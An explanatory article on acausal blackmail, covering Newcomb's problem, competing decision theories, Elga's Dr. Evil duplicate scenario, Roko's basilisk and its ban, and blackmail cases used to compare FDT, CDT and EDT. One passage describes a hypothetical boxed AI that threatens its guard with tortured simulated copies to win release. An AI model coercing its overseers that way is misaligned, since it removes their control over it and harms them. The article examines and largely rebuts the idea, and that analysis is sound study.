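# Acausal blackmail: threats made through simulation and prediction

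## How an agent could threaten someone it never meets

Acausal blackmail is a threat by an agent that never meets or contacts its target. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. *Roko's Basilisk*, an article on the related Alignment Forum, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob are agents who know each other's source code, but Alice lives earlier than Bob. Bob's code produces things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Bob cannot contact Alice in the past, but she can read his code, see what he will do if she keeps the money, and decide to pay.

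In this literature, a threat, also called "blackmail" or "extortion", is a plan to harm a target unless the target complies, where the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do the harm. Someone who starts torturing prisoners only to extract a fee is therefore making a threat, while someone who already tortures them for pleasure and offers to stop for a fee is selling something, even if the sale is repugnant.

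"Acausal" means that the threat works through simulation, prediction or similarity of reasoning, with no signal or physical influence passing between the agents. A commenter in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* uses the word strictly, ruling out any direct or indirect causal channel and leaving only each side's modelling of the other. Few of the standard examples meet this definition. Alice's money does travel forward to Bob, and two of the cases below include a message. They are still worth studying because in each of them the threatener's power over the target comes from a copy or a forecast of the target, and we can then ask what happens without the message.

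### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The idea that a prediction can affect the person it is about goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it expected her to take only that box. The predictor has since left, and the contents of the boxes are fixed.

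If she treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. But whatever the opaque box contains, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a conflict between auspiciousness (whether an act is a good sign) and efficacy (whether it brings about good results).

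Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act that would be the best news, which is taking one box. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, tells her to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. It also recommends one box, because the predictor's model of her must give the same answer she gives, just as two working calculators must agree about a sum. EDT and FDT give different advice when a correlation involves no prediction. If a lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer, simple versions of EDT would advise against smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. FDT would not, because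 the lesion does not model anyone's choice.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem gives out money, but a predictor could also blackmail agents by harming those it expects to refuse a demand. The threatener can run copies of the target and mistreat those that refuse, or it can forecast the target's behaviour without copying anyone. How much the target's decision theory matters depends on which method the threatener uses.

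### Threats through simulation

The standard case of blackmail by copying comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The PDF writes that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, and is keeping Dup in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so both of them are reading this message now. If in the next ten minutes Dup does what corresponds to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. The puzzle is whether Dr. Evil should surrender.

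Dup has the same memories as Dr. Evil, so either of them could reason that he is Dr. Evil, that nobody can touch him, and that he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

This reasoning relies on a principle Elga calls Indifference: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." A centered world is a possible world with a person and a time marked in it. Two centered worlds are similar when they share the same possible world and the marked people cannot tell from their own experience which of the two situations they are in. Restricting the principle to a single possible world avoids the absurd requirement that people give even odds to being a brain in a vat in a different universe. The principle applies only to the extent that the target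 already believes the copies exist alongside the original.

Suppose the threatener makes n copies of a selfish target, who cares only about what happens to himself. Under this principle, he gives probability 1/(n + 1) to being the original and n/(n + 1) to being a copy. By surrendering, he loses L (the value of his plans, in Dr. Evil's case) if he is the original and nothing if he is a copy, whose battlestation is fake. By refusing, he loses nothing if he is the original and T, the badness of torture, if he is a copy. Surrender is therefore the better choice when nT is greater than L. A single duplicate is enough if torture is worse than losing the plans. If the plans matter a hundred times as much to him as avoiding torture, the PDF needs more than a hundred duplicates.

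Elga tries to derive the even split from a thought experiment. A man called Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate him whichever way it lands. When he wakes, he should still give heads a 10% chance. Learning that he is Al should not change this, since the coin had no bearing on the duplication. Elga's controversial claim is that the chance should also stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. To support this, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. Elga argues that whoever wakes knows no more about the coin than Al did the night before. If so, "tails and I am Al" must be as probable as "tails and I am the duplicate", and the same holds for heads, so he should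 consider himself equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021), the physicist Alan Guth and his colleagues Azhar and Namjoo say they think the coma step assumes what it is meant to prove. The coma ties Al's identity to the coin, so any opinion about one bears on the other. Suppose that, before he considers the coma, he is 90% sure of being Al. Bayes' theorem then raises his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began 50% sure of being Al. Still, Guth and his colleagues regard that even split as a reasonable default for someone with no evidence either way, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. They object to the proof, and *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) likewise treats the principle as resting on plausibility,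 since the laws of probability do not imply it.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Brian Weatherson (2005) rejects the principle itself. He distinguishes risk, where one has good reason to assign a particular probability (as with a roulette wheel), from uncertainty, where one does not (Keynes's example was the price of copper twenty years ahead). He argues that not knowing whether one is the original or the duplicate is a case of uncertainty, and that Elga's principle turns ignorance into a precise guide to action. One can treat the two possibilities alike without giving each a probability of exactly one half, for example by assigning both the range 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1. Weatherson adds that the principle fails when there are infinitely many duplicates. Each serial number then gets probability zero, although the target is certain to have one of them, which breaks a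 standard rule for adding probabilities.

This helps Dr. Evil less than one might hope. Surrender is his better option whenever his credence in being a copy exceeds L/(L + T). If torture is nine times as bad as losing his plans, that threshold is 10%, and the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8 lies above it. He lacks a clear answer only if the range spans the threshold, and the PDF can lower the threshold by threatening something worse. Weatherson's view does cast doubt on the multiplication by n. If ignorance about one's identity yields no definite numbers, a thousand copies need not make the target a thousand times more worried than one copy would.

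Elga admits he is uncomfortable with a different consequence of his conclusion, that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each facing torture if it *surrenders*. The PDF could respond with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions. With m defensive copies, the condition for surrender becomes nT > L + mT, so the outcome depends on who can make more copies.

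In a 2010 LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described an AI that makes such a threat. Dave guards an AI confined to a "box", a computer whose only connection to the outside world is conversation with him. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him. It will start them all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture any copy that refuses to release it for a thousand subjective years. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists the threat among the more speculative ways an AI might talk its way out.

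On paper, several million copies make n so large that a selfish guard should give in even if releasing the AI would cost him a million times more than the torture. However, Dave lacks something Dr. Evil had, which is a guarantee that the message is true. It is hard to see how an AI that knows him only through a text terminal could reproduce his memories and sensations. Suppose he gives a 1% chance to the claim that the copies exist. Elga's principle divides credence within a possible world, so it can split up that 1% between Dave and his copies, but it cannot enlarge it. However many millions the AI announces, his credence in being a copy stays below 1%. (Some philosophers hold that one's own existence is evidence for worlds with many observers like oneself. On that view the cap disappears.)

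None of this requires an unusual decision theory. If Dave is a copy, his refusal causes his torture in the ordinary way, because the AI running him registers his answer and acts on it. Even a CDT agent who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem would give in to the threat in the PDF, given even odds of being a copy and enough fear of torture. The only strange part is Dave's uncertainty about which one he is. A guard who cares about his copies as he would about other people doesn't need that uncertainty to feel threatened, since he would see the copies as hostages.

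But both stories depend on a message, and it is not clear how the threats would work without one. A copy must have the same experiences as the original, so a threatener that cannot send a message to the original cannot send one to the copies either. A copy that received one would know it was a copy, because the original could not have received it. Unless the target learns from some other source that copies exist and what their maker wants, it has to work this out alone.

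### Threats through prediction

A threatener can predict what its target will do without copying anyone, and make its plan depend on that prediction. The target works out the plan by reasoning about the threatener. Bob and Alice are one example, and the best-known is Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI threatens people in the present. Prediction may also take less computation than copying. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch argues that agents seeking agreement at a distance would do better to write arguments or formal proofs about each other than to run simulations. If A simulates B while B simulates A, the nesting never ends, but a proof can refer to itself without this regress.

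For the threat to work, four things must hold.

- The target must model the threatener. It has to infer that the threatener exists or might exist, what it wants, and what it would do after a refusal. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post addressed to anxious readers, holds that this is where threats against humans fail, because vaguely imagining a future AI is nothing like modelling one in enough detail to strike a specific deal with it. There is also a problem familiar from Pascal's wager, which a contributor to *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raises: if one such agent is possible then so are countless rivals, and they all want different things.
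- The threatener must predict the target. *Acausal trade*, a reference article on the friendly counterpart of blackmail, lists several ways it could do so: by knowing the target's source code, by having a similar mental architecture, or by simulating or analysing the target's behaviour. The prediction need not be perfect, but it has to track how the target responds to the threat, which is harder than guessing what the target would have done anyway.
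- The target's choice must depend on the threat. A CDT agent with no causal link to the threatener will ignore it, since nothing the agent does can alter the threatener's conduct. An EDT agent may comply, because compliance would be good news about how the threatener behaves. FDT agents, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, resist extortion.
- Follow-through, meaning that the threatener actually does the harm after a refusal, must be credible. By then the harm costs something and can no longer change the target's answer. A threatener would therefore like the target to believe in the threat without ever having to pay for it, as *Worrying less about acausal extortion* observes, and a target capable of modelling the threatener can see this too.

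Ordinary blackmailers make their threats credible through a reputation or a gang. *Acausal trade* points out that agents completely cut off from each other have no reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement to rely on. Credibility has to come from the target's understanding of how the threatener makes decisions, so a target that understands such agents better may be more exposed. A human who cannot tell a committed threatener from a bluffing one gives neither much reason to threaten them.

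### When a threat pays

If all four conditions hold well enough for a threatener to consider making the threat, simple arithmetic, which is not taken from any of the works above, can determine whether the threat is worth making. Let b be the probability that the target does what the threatener wants without a threat, and q the probability that it does so under the threat. The threatener gains G if the target complies and loses C by carrying out the threat.

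Without the threat, the threatener expects bG. With it, the threatener expects qG from compliance and loses C whenever the target refuses, for a total of qG − (1 − q)C. So the threat pays when

(q − b)G > (1 − q)C,

or, solving for q, when q is greater than (bG + C)/(G + C).

Suppose b = 0, G = 100 and C = 10. The threat is worth making if q exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. If the threatener loses only 1 by following through, a compliance rate of just over 1% is enough. If it loses as much as compliance is worth, more than half its targets must give in. The threatener gains less by threatening a target that was fairly likely to cooperate anyway. With b at 20%, G = 100 and C = 10, q has to exceed about 27%. Any resources used to set up the threat, such as those for running millions of simulated guards, also belong on the right-hand side of the inequality, because they are used whether or not anyone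 refuses.

A threatener might threaten a hundred targets that it cannot tell apart. If ten comply, it gains 1,000 and spends 900 punishing the other ninety, for a net gain of 100. If nine comply, it gains 900 and spends 910, so it would have done better to leave everyone alone. Because punishing a target takes so little compared with what compliance brings in, only near-total refusal deters the threat. At ten per cent compliance, ninety refusers are punished because the ten who complied made the threat worthwhile. A threatener that can predict each target's response can threaten only the ten who will comply and never has to punish anyone. A refuser's safety then depends on the threatener predicting the refusal correctly.

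## Roko's basilisk: the argument, the ban and the objections

The best-known threat through prediction appeared on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, in a post by the user Roko. Many of his readers supported the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a group that hoped to build a safe superintelligent AI. The day before, Roko had written about how such people could give as much as possible to this effort without feeling guilty about neglecting their families. In the new post, he considered what the AI might one day do to people who gave too little. Readers later called the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because just learning of the argument was supposed to put people at risk.

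### The argument

The AI Roko had in mind would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), a goal that LessWrong's founder, Yudkowsky (2004), had proposed six years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he mistakenly thinks the diamond is inside. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, which holds the diamond. CEV extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed.

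Roko's argument can be reconstructed in five steps.

1. An AI with these values would wish it had existed sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, so if it could have prevented those deaths, arriving one minute earlier would have saved about a hundred lives.
2. People living before the AI can help it along by giving money to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.
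3. Some of them would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
4. The AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than all of their disposable income.
5. A threat can influence only people who foresee it, so those who had thought the argument through would be the likeliest targets.

An article on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, is also titled *Roko's Basilisk* and quotes the central passage. Roko admitted the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He imagined a future that was delightful for people who had ignored existential risks and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to reduce them. Giving more out of fear might make matters worse, since it would show the AI that fear worked. He proposed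 buying a lottery ticket after firmly resolving to donate any winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer would win, and Roko thought this would count as keeping the bargain.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that followed CEV if it would torture its own supporters, though people often describe the basilisk as an attempt to frighten readers into donating. He said in the comments that the Institute should replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When another user objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the Institute's gates than to increase donations, Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob.

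The argument needs an unusual decision theory to support the commitment to punish, as the earlier example of Alice and Bob shows. Suppose Bob follows CDT. By the time he exists, Alice has either left him the money or kept it, and punishing her cannot change that. He will not waste resources on it, and Alice, who can read his code, will foresee this and keep her money. Bob can threaten her only if he treats their decisions as linked. Alice predicts his decision by, in effect, running his code in her head, so she will have foreseen whatever he decides. He can then reason that if he is an agent who punishes, Alice will have foreseen punishment and paid. Roko relied on timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT proposed by Yudkowsky, which allows agents separated in time to coordinate in this way.

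### Would the AI punish anyone?

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces a 2014 Reddit comment in which Yudkowsky began with the obstacle he called the most blatant, which is that torturing people for their past decisions would use up resources and could not make the AI arrive any earlier. The same obstacle stops Bob if he follows CDT.

But some decision theories reject this reasoning, and the usual argument for them uses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe two identical agents that must each cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent assumes that its copy will cooperate with some fixed probability p. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The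 copy does the same, and each gets 1. An agent that recognises that both must make the same choice compares 2 with 1 and cooperates, although its choice has no effect on the copy's. An AI that reasons this way takes account of things it does not cause, so it need not accept that punishing the past is pointless. Yudkowsky concedes that most challenges to mutual defection also challenge the obvious reason why the basilisk would fail.

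Two copies of an agent choose alike because they run the same algorithm. Since a donor in 2010 and a superintelligence run different algorithms, the only link between their choices is what the donor knows about the AI.

Even if acausal reasoning would favour punishment, an AI that started out with CDT would not naturally adopt this policy. It might well rewrite itself to keep promises and carry out threats, since that would be useful in future dealings, but it would bind itself only for problems that begin after the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that is about to face a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and its own payoff will be 2 instead of 1. If its first chance comes after the copying, it will not change itself, because it regards the copy's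 choices as independent of its own. Donors in 2010 made their choices long before any such AI existed, so it would have no reason to commit itself to punishing them. This argument does not apply to an AI that reasons acausally from the start, which is the kind Roko was writing about. Soares and Fallenstein also regard the CDT agent's neglect of the past as a flaw, and a designer who corrected it would remove this protection.

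Yudkowsky also objected to Roko's particular AI. He put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero. If he ever expected a design to do that, he wrote, "I would just build a different AI instead". His 2004 proposal offers some support for this. In it, he distinguishes what is "human" from what is "humane", meaning what humans wish they were, and wants the AI to reflect people's wish to be humane. He would also require much more agreement before the AI took a specific positive action than before it prevented something. A plan to torture donors seems unlikely to pass that test, especially over the donors' objections.

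Roko could reply that nobody knew what humanity's idealised wishes would turn out to be. Yudkowsky himself allows that people today might find some of them incomprehensible, and an AI counting a hundred lives lost every minute might decide that torturing some donors was worth it. Yudkowsky's promise to build a different AI if CEV would lead to punishment hardly rebuts Roko, who wanted the same thing but disagreed about whether CEV would lead to punishment. An appeal to humane values also does not cover an AI whose makers were careless or cruel.

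Even a cruel AI would rather have people believe the threat than spend resources carrying it out. Yudkowsky compares this to persuading the other player in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate and then defecting. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asks why torture would not still be worthwhile if it made people even slightly more likely to cooperate. Torture could have that effect only if people could distinguish an AI that would really punish them from one that was bluffing. Yudkowsky thinks two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might be able to do this.

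### Can a human be a target?

Yudkowsky thinks that nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to get blackmailed this way even by trying. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, written in 2023 by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, suggests that one would want at least a planet-sized brain before attempting it.

People know that the tax office will fine them for not paying, without simulating its staff, because it has published rules and has fined others before. Nobody has the code of a future superintelligence or any record of its behaviour, so a target has no comparable basis for working out by abstract argument whether it would punish them.

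Even if a reader in 2010 imagined an AI that punishes people who don't donate, and someone later built an AI just like it, that AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone. The reader's fear came from a forum post and would have been the same if the AI had turned out to be merciful. The threat makes sense only if the reader's expectations depend on what the AI would really do, and no human can form such expectations. This is the main reason writers on the subject, including people who take acausal reasoning seriously, conclude that nobody needs to worry about the basilisk. Raemon knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and are not worried about extortion. When someone argued in April 2026 that the basilisk might work on humans after all, LessWrong's readers voted the post down to −8 points.

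Another problem is that many of the targets would be dead by the time the AI arrived, so it would have to punish simulations of them. RationalWiki points out that much of the information needed to reconstruct them accurately would no longer exist. The targets would also have to care what happened to their simulations. Dr. Evil had a selfish reason to care, because he might have been the duplicate, but Roko did not use that argument.

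Even a target who took the threat seriously would have to decide which AI to obey. RationalWiki's *Roko's Basilisk* answers the threat with the standard "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are so high. A different god might punish people for believing out of self-interest, and a different AI might punish people for helping to create it. In a story by Harlan Ellison, a supercomputer that hates its own existence kills all but five people and torments the survivors. Anyone who expected an AI like that should try to stop AI development rather than fund it. According to the article, Yudkowsky mentioned the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and Roko endorsed the "many gods" reply in 2020.

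The possible AIs need not be equally likely. People who build an AI presumably want it to exist, so perhaps an AI that is glad to exist is more probable than one that resents existing. A target could then weigh the rival demands by their probability instead of treating them as cancelling out. But an AI can be glad to exist without wanting to torture those who did not help, and the target has little basis for estimating how many would want to torture them. Some anxious readers conclude that with so many possible threateners, they will suffer whatever they do. Yet a threatener can't expect compliance from someone who can't tell which of countless demands to meet, so it has no reason to threaten that person.

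These objections concern humans as they are now. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably does not work, but is "pretty worried" about what happens after someone develops advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values. AIs might understand one another well enough to make such threats, and the argument from human ignorance would not apply to them.

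### The ban and its aftermath

Yudkowsky's first response to Roko's post was furious. He called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think about superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive to follow through on blackmail. He wrote that the right course was to engage in beneficial acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky said he was banning the post partly to spare other people the same. Within four hours he had deleted the post and all the discussion below it. In a notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, which he hoped was the case.

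Many people took this to mean that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He later explained on Reddit that he had thought Roko's version obviously wrong but feared that some variant of it might work. He was also shocked that Roko thought he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people for having it, and had promptly posted it in public. Yudkowsky saw no benefit in anyone reading the post, so he saw no reason to leave it up. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and he called the removal "a huge mistake". His original reply is fairly consistent with this account. In it, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about distant blackmailers knew the necessary details, and he was not sure he knew them himself. But readers who saw mainly the capital letters and the deletion could easily miss these doubts.

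The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the idea famous. Journalists writing about LessWrong kept mentioning it, while the site's users could not openly explain why they rejected it. According to RationalWiki's editors, the comments that moderators removed were mostly counterarguments, so frightened readers lost the arguments most likely to reassure them. Some of these readers asked RationalWiki for help, and its editors created their article in response. One LessWrong user protested against the censorship by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time a moderator deleted a post.

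It is less clear how many people believed the argument. Roko evidently took it seriously. A few months later he wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, and he put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500. *Roko's Basilisk* describes commenters who thought that reading his post had made the AI more likely to punish them, but also says that the original comments contained extensive refutations.

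The best figures come from an opt-in 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers. Of the 1,606 people who answered a question about whether they had felt anxious about the basilisk, 8.8% said they had, and another 11.8% said they had but that they worried about everything. RationalWiki's editors see this as evidence of continuing concern. However, the question covered even a moment's unease, and only about 6% of respondents had ever worried for as long as a day. Asked about the argument itself, 72% said it was incorrect, 23% said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% (75 people) simply said it was correct. Eight of those 75 had also said they did not know what the argument was, and in most surveys a few per cent of people will agree with almost anything. But people who believed the argument may have avoided the survey or hidden their views,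 so the true figure could be higher.

A small number of people still find the idea very distressing. LessWrong's moderators hear from about one new user a month who is worried about acausal extortion, according to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. Raemon has found that explanations rarely satisfy these users, because they then look for a special case the explanation missed. He argues that they should stop if thinking about extortion in detail is dangerous, and that they are mostly wasting their time if it is not. He recommends sleep, exercise and time with friends, and a therapist for anyone who cannot stop worrying.

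## Whether a rational agent should refuse

A target lacks the protection that ignorance gives humans if it understands the threatener well and the threatener can predict it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a target should refuse, and their main example is a case they call Mechanical Blackmail.

### Mechanical Blackmail

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and another agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program starts, she cannot stop it, and it will stop only if the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions are always correct. When the program starts, it sends the agent a letter. Should an agent who receives the letter pay?

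A CDT agent takes it as given that the program is running and compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. An EDT agent who has read the letter makes the same comparison. Both pay, and the blackmailer, who foresees this, starts the program. An FDT agent refuses because she considers what would happen if her decision procedure output "pay" or "refuse" in response to such a letter. If it output "pay", the blackmailer would foresee this and she would lose $1,000. If it output "refuse", the blackmailer would foresee that and never start the program or send the letter, so she would lose nothing.

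An FDT agent would refuse even after the letter arrived. She chooses between policies, meaning rules that fix what she does in each situation, and under a policy of refusing she would not have received the letter. A CDT agent can see the advantage of refusing before any letter arrives, and would pay for a device that bound her to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares say an FDT agent needs no device, because she always acts as she would have bound herself to act.

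Sometimes a CDT agent would not use the device even if she had it. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Soares and an anonymous critic, describes a researcher who obtains an AI's source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher has the code but before the researcher decides. An AI that follows CDT sees no point in rewriting itself once the researcher has the code, just as it would see none after being copied for a prisoner's dilemma, so it pays.

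### How accurate the predictor must be

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, but never the reverse. If the error rate is 0.09%, a refuser expects to lose $900 and a payer $1,000, so an FDT agent still refuses. They add that the agent would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, at which a refuser expects to lose $1,100.

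A real blackmailer would presumably overlook some payers too. Suppose she predicts correctly with probability p whichever kind of agent she faces, and let D be the demand and L the damage. A payer gets the letter with probability p and expects to lose pD. A refuser gets it with probability 1 − p and expects to lose (1 − p)L. Refusing is better when

pD > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(L + D).

With a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, refusing is better only if p exceeds about 99.9%. At 99%, an agent who pays expects to lose $990 and one who refuses expects to lose $10,000, so FDT would recommend paying. The paper does not include this calculation, which assumes that the agent cares about money in proportion to the amount, that the blackmailer makes one demand and always acts on her prediction, and that nobody else changes their behaviour in response to the agent's policy. If paying once would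 attract further demands, D should include them, which lowers the threshold.

How accurate the predictor must be for refusal to be worthwhile depends only on the ratio of demand to damage. In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version of the case, the demand is $100 million and the damage $150 million, so refusal is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than 60% of the time. Small demands backed by enormous harm are the hardest to refuse.

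The assumption that the blackmailer always acts on her prediction is plausible only if nearly all agents would pay. A leak costs her $1,000,000 as well, so by the earlier condition for a threat to be profitable, more than 99.9% of the agents she targets must give in. If half of all agents were payers and her predictions were right 99% of the time, 99% of her targets would pay, and she would still lose about $9,000 per attempt. At that accuracy, she breaks even only if about 91% of all agents are payers. An individual she targets may do best to pay, but her blackmail is profitable only because nearly everyone else pays too. If enough of those agents use the same decision procedure, its output determines whether she makes threats at all, and refusal looks better again.

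### XOR Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use another case to separate FDT from EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on reading a letter from the predictor. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay (an "exclusive or", or XOR). The predictor explains all this in the letter.

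An EDT agent who gets the letter pays. Given that it arrived, paying would mean that her house is sound and refusing would mean that it is infested, and she would much rather learn that it is sound. A CDT agent refuses because the termites are either there or not, and paying will not change that. An FDT agent refuses because the output of her decision procedure affects the circumstances in which the letter arrives, but not how likely termites are.

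In the MIRI exchange, Soares points out that a refuser gets the letter exactly when she has termites, and a payer gets it exactly when she doesn't. A policy of paying the $1,000 only ensures that the letter, when it comes, is good news. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an AI investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. A refuser's expected loss is $0.6 million, and a payer's is $100.2 million.

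Despite its name, the case involves no threat, since the predictor did not bring the termites and will do nothing to a homeowner who refuses. But it shows that anyone who can arrange for an EDT agent's acts to coincide with good or bad news can exploit her.

### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), calls FDT's advice about blackmail insane. In his example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, so even a committed refuser might be blackmailed. The victim is also certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmailers. Under FDT, he should still accept ruin, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since the victim is already being blackmailed: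 "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

One commenter on Schwarz's post correctly notes that FDT would pay the $1 if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, the threshold above is 99.9999%. But Schwarz's argument only needs a blackmailer who exceeds the threshold and still errs occasionally, because the rare refuser who gets a letter from her loses everything to save $1.

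Soares answers that the predictor must consider what the agent would do on receiving the letter before deciding whether to send it. An agent who refused in the predictor's imagination but paid in reality would do better than one who paid in both or refused in both, but no agent can do this against a good predictor. Soares says that forcing a contradiction in this way "never works, but it always would've worked".

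Schwarz accepts that FDT agents receive fewer demands but denies that this is the right test. Among people who have received the letter, those who follow CDT lose $1, while those who follow FDT lose everything. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare agents' overall results in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what an agent does and not on which theory it follows. They admit they cannot yet define fairness formally, and Schwarz thinks the definition they need is tailored to FDT. He also says neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

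In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave has good reason to become someone who visibly ignores threats, because the master would then gain nothing by making them. Suppose he does, but the master forgets and threatens to detonate the bomb unless he gets a coconut. Parfit held that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, but that it would be irrational to ignore this threat. Soares can reply that someone who would hand over the coconut never became a threat-ignorer. Parfit could agree and still call the refusal irrational. On both views, an agent that can reliably change its own dispositions before anyone predicts it should make the same preparations. The views differ when it is too late for that, as with the AI whose code the researcher already had.

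Some critics of FDT strengthen the objection by making refusal fatal. They replace the incriminating program with a curse that kills both parties unless the agent pays $1,000, and point out that a dead agent gets no benefit from the situations in which nobody threatened her. A refuser never faces the curse if the predictor is perfect, and otherwise the accuracy threshold applies. Someone who regards death as equivalent to losing $10 million should refuse only if the predictor is right more than 99.99% of the time, and someone who would not give up her life for any sum should pay any predictor who might be wrong. FDT therefore recommends risking death much less often than the example suggests. Its defenders add that if an agent would do anything to stay alive, anyone able to kill her can make her do anything.

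Schwarz also doubts that FDT's comparisons are well defined. The decision procedure is a fixed mathematical function. If it outputs "refuse" when given the letter, then supposing that it outputs "pay" is supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including both that the blackmailer starts the program and that she does not. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for handling such suppositions, and they list finding one as a main open problem. They reply that CDT is no better off, because any deterministic agent will do only one thing and so must imagine something impossible whenever it weighs alternatives. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor, for example, imagines that the predictor gets it wrong.

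Schwarz rejects the comparison, since a CDT agent can imagine that her procedure recommended the other act without holding its real output fixed. He asks why FDT does not also use an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who refuses". Such agents could easily exist, and a good predictor would not blackmail them. With this change, FDT would still recommend refusing in Mechanical Blackmail, so the objection weakens FDT as a formal theory more than it weakens the case for refusing.

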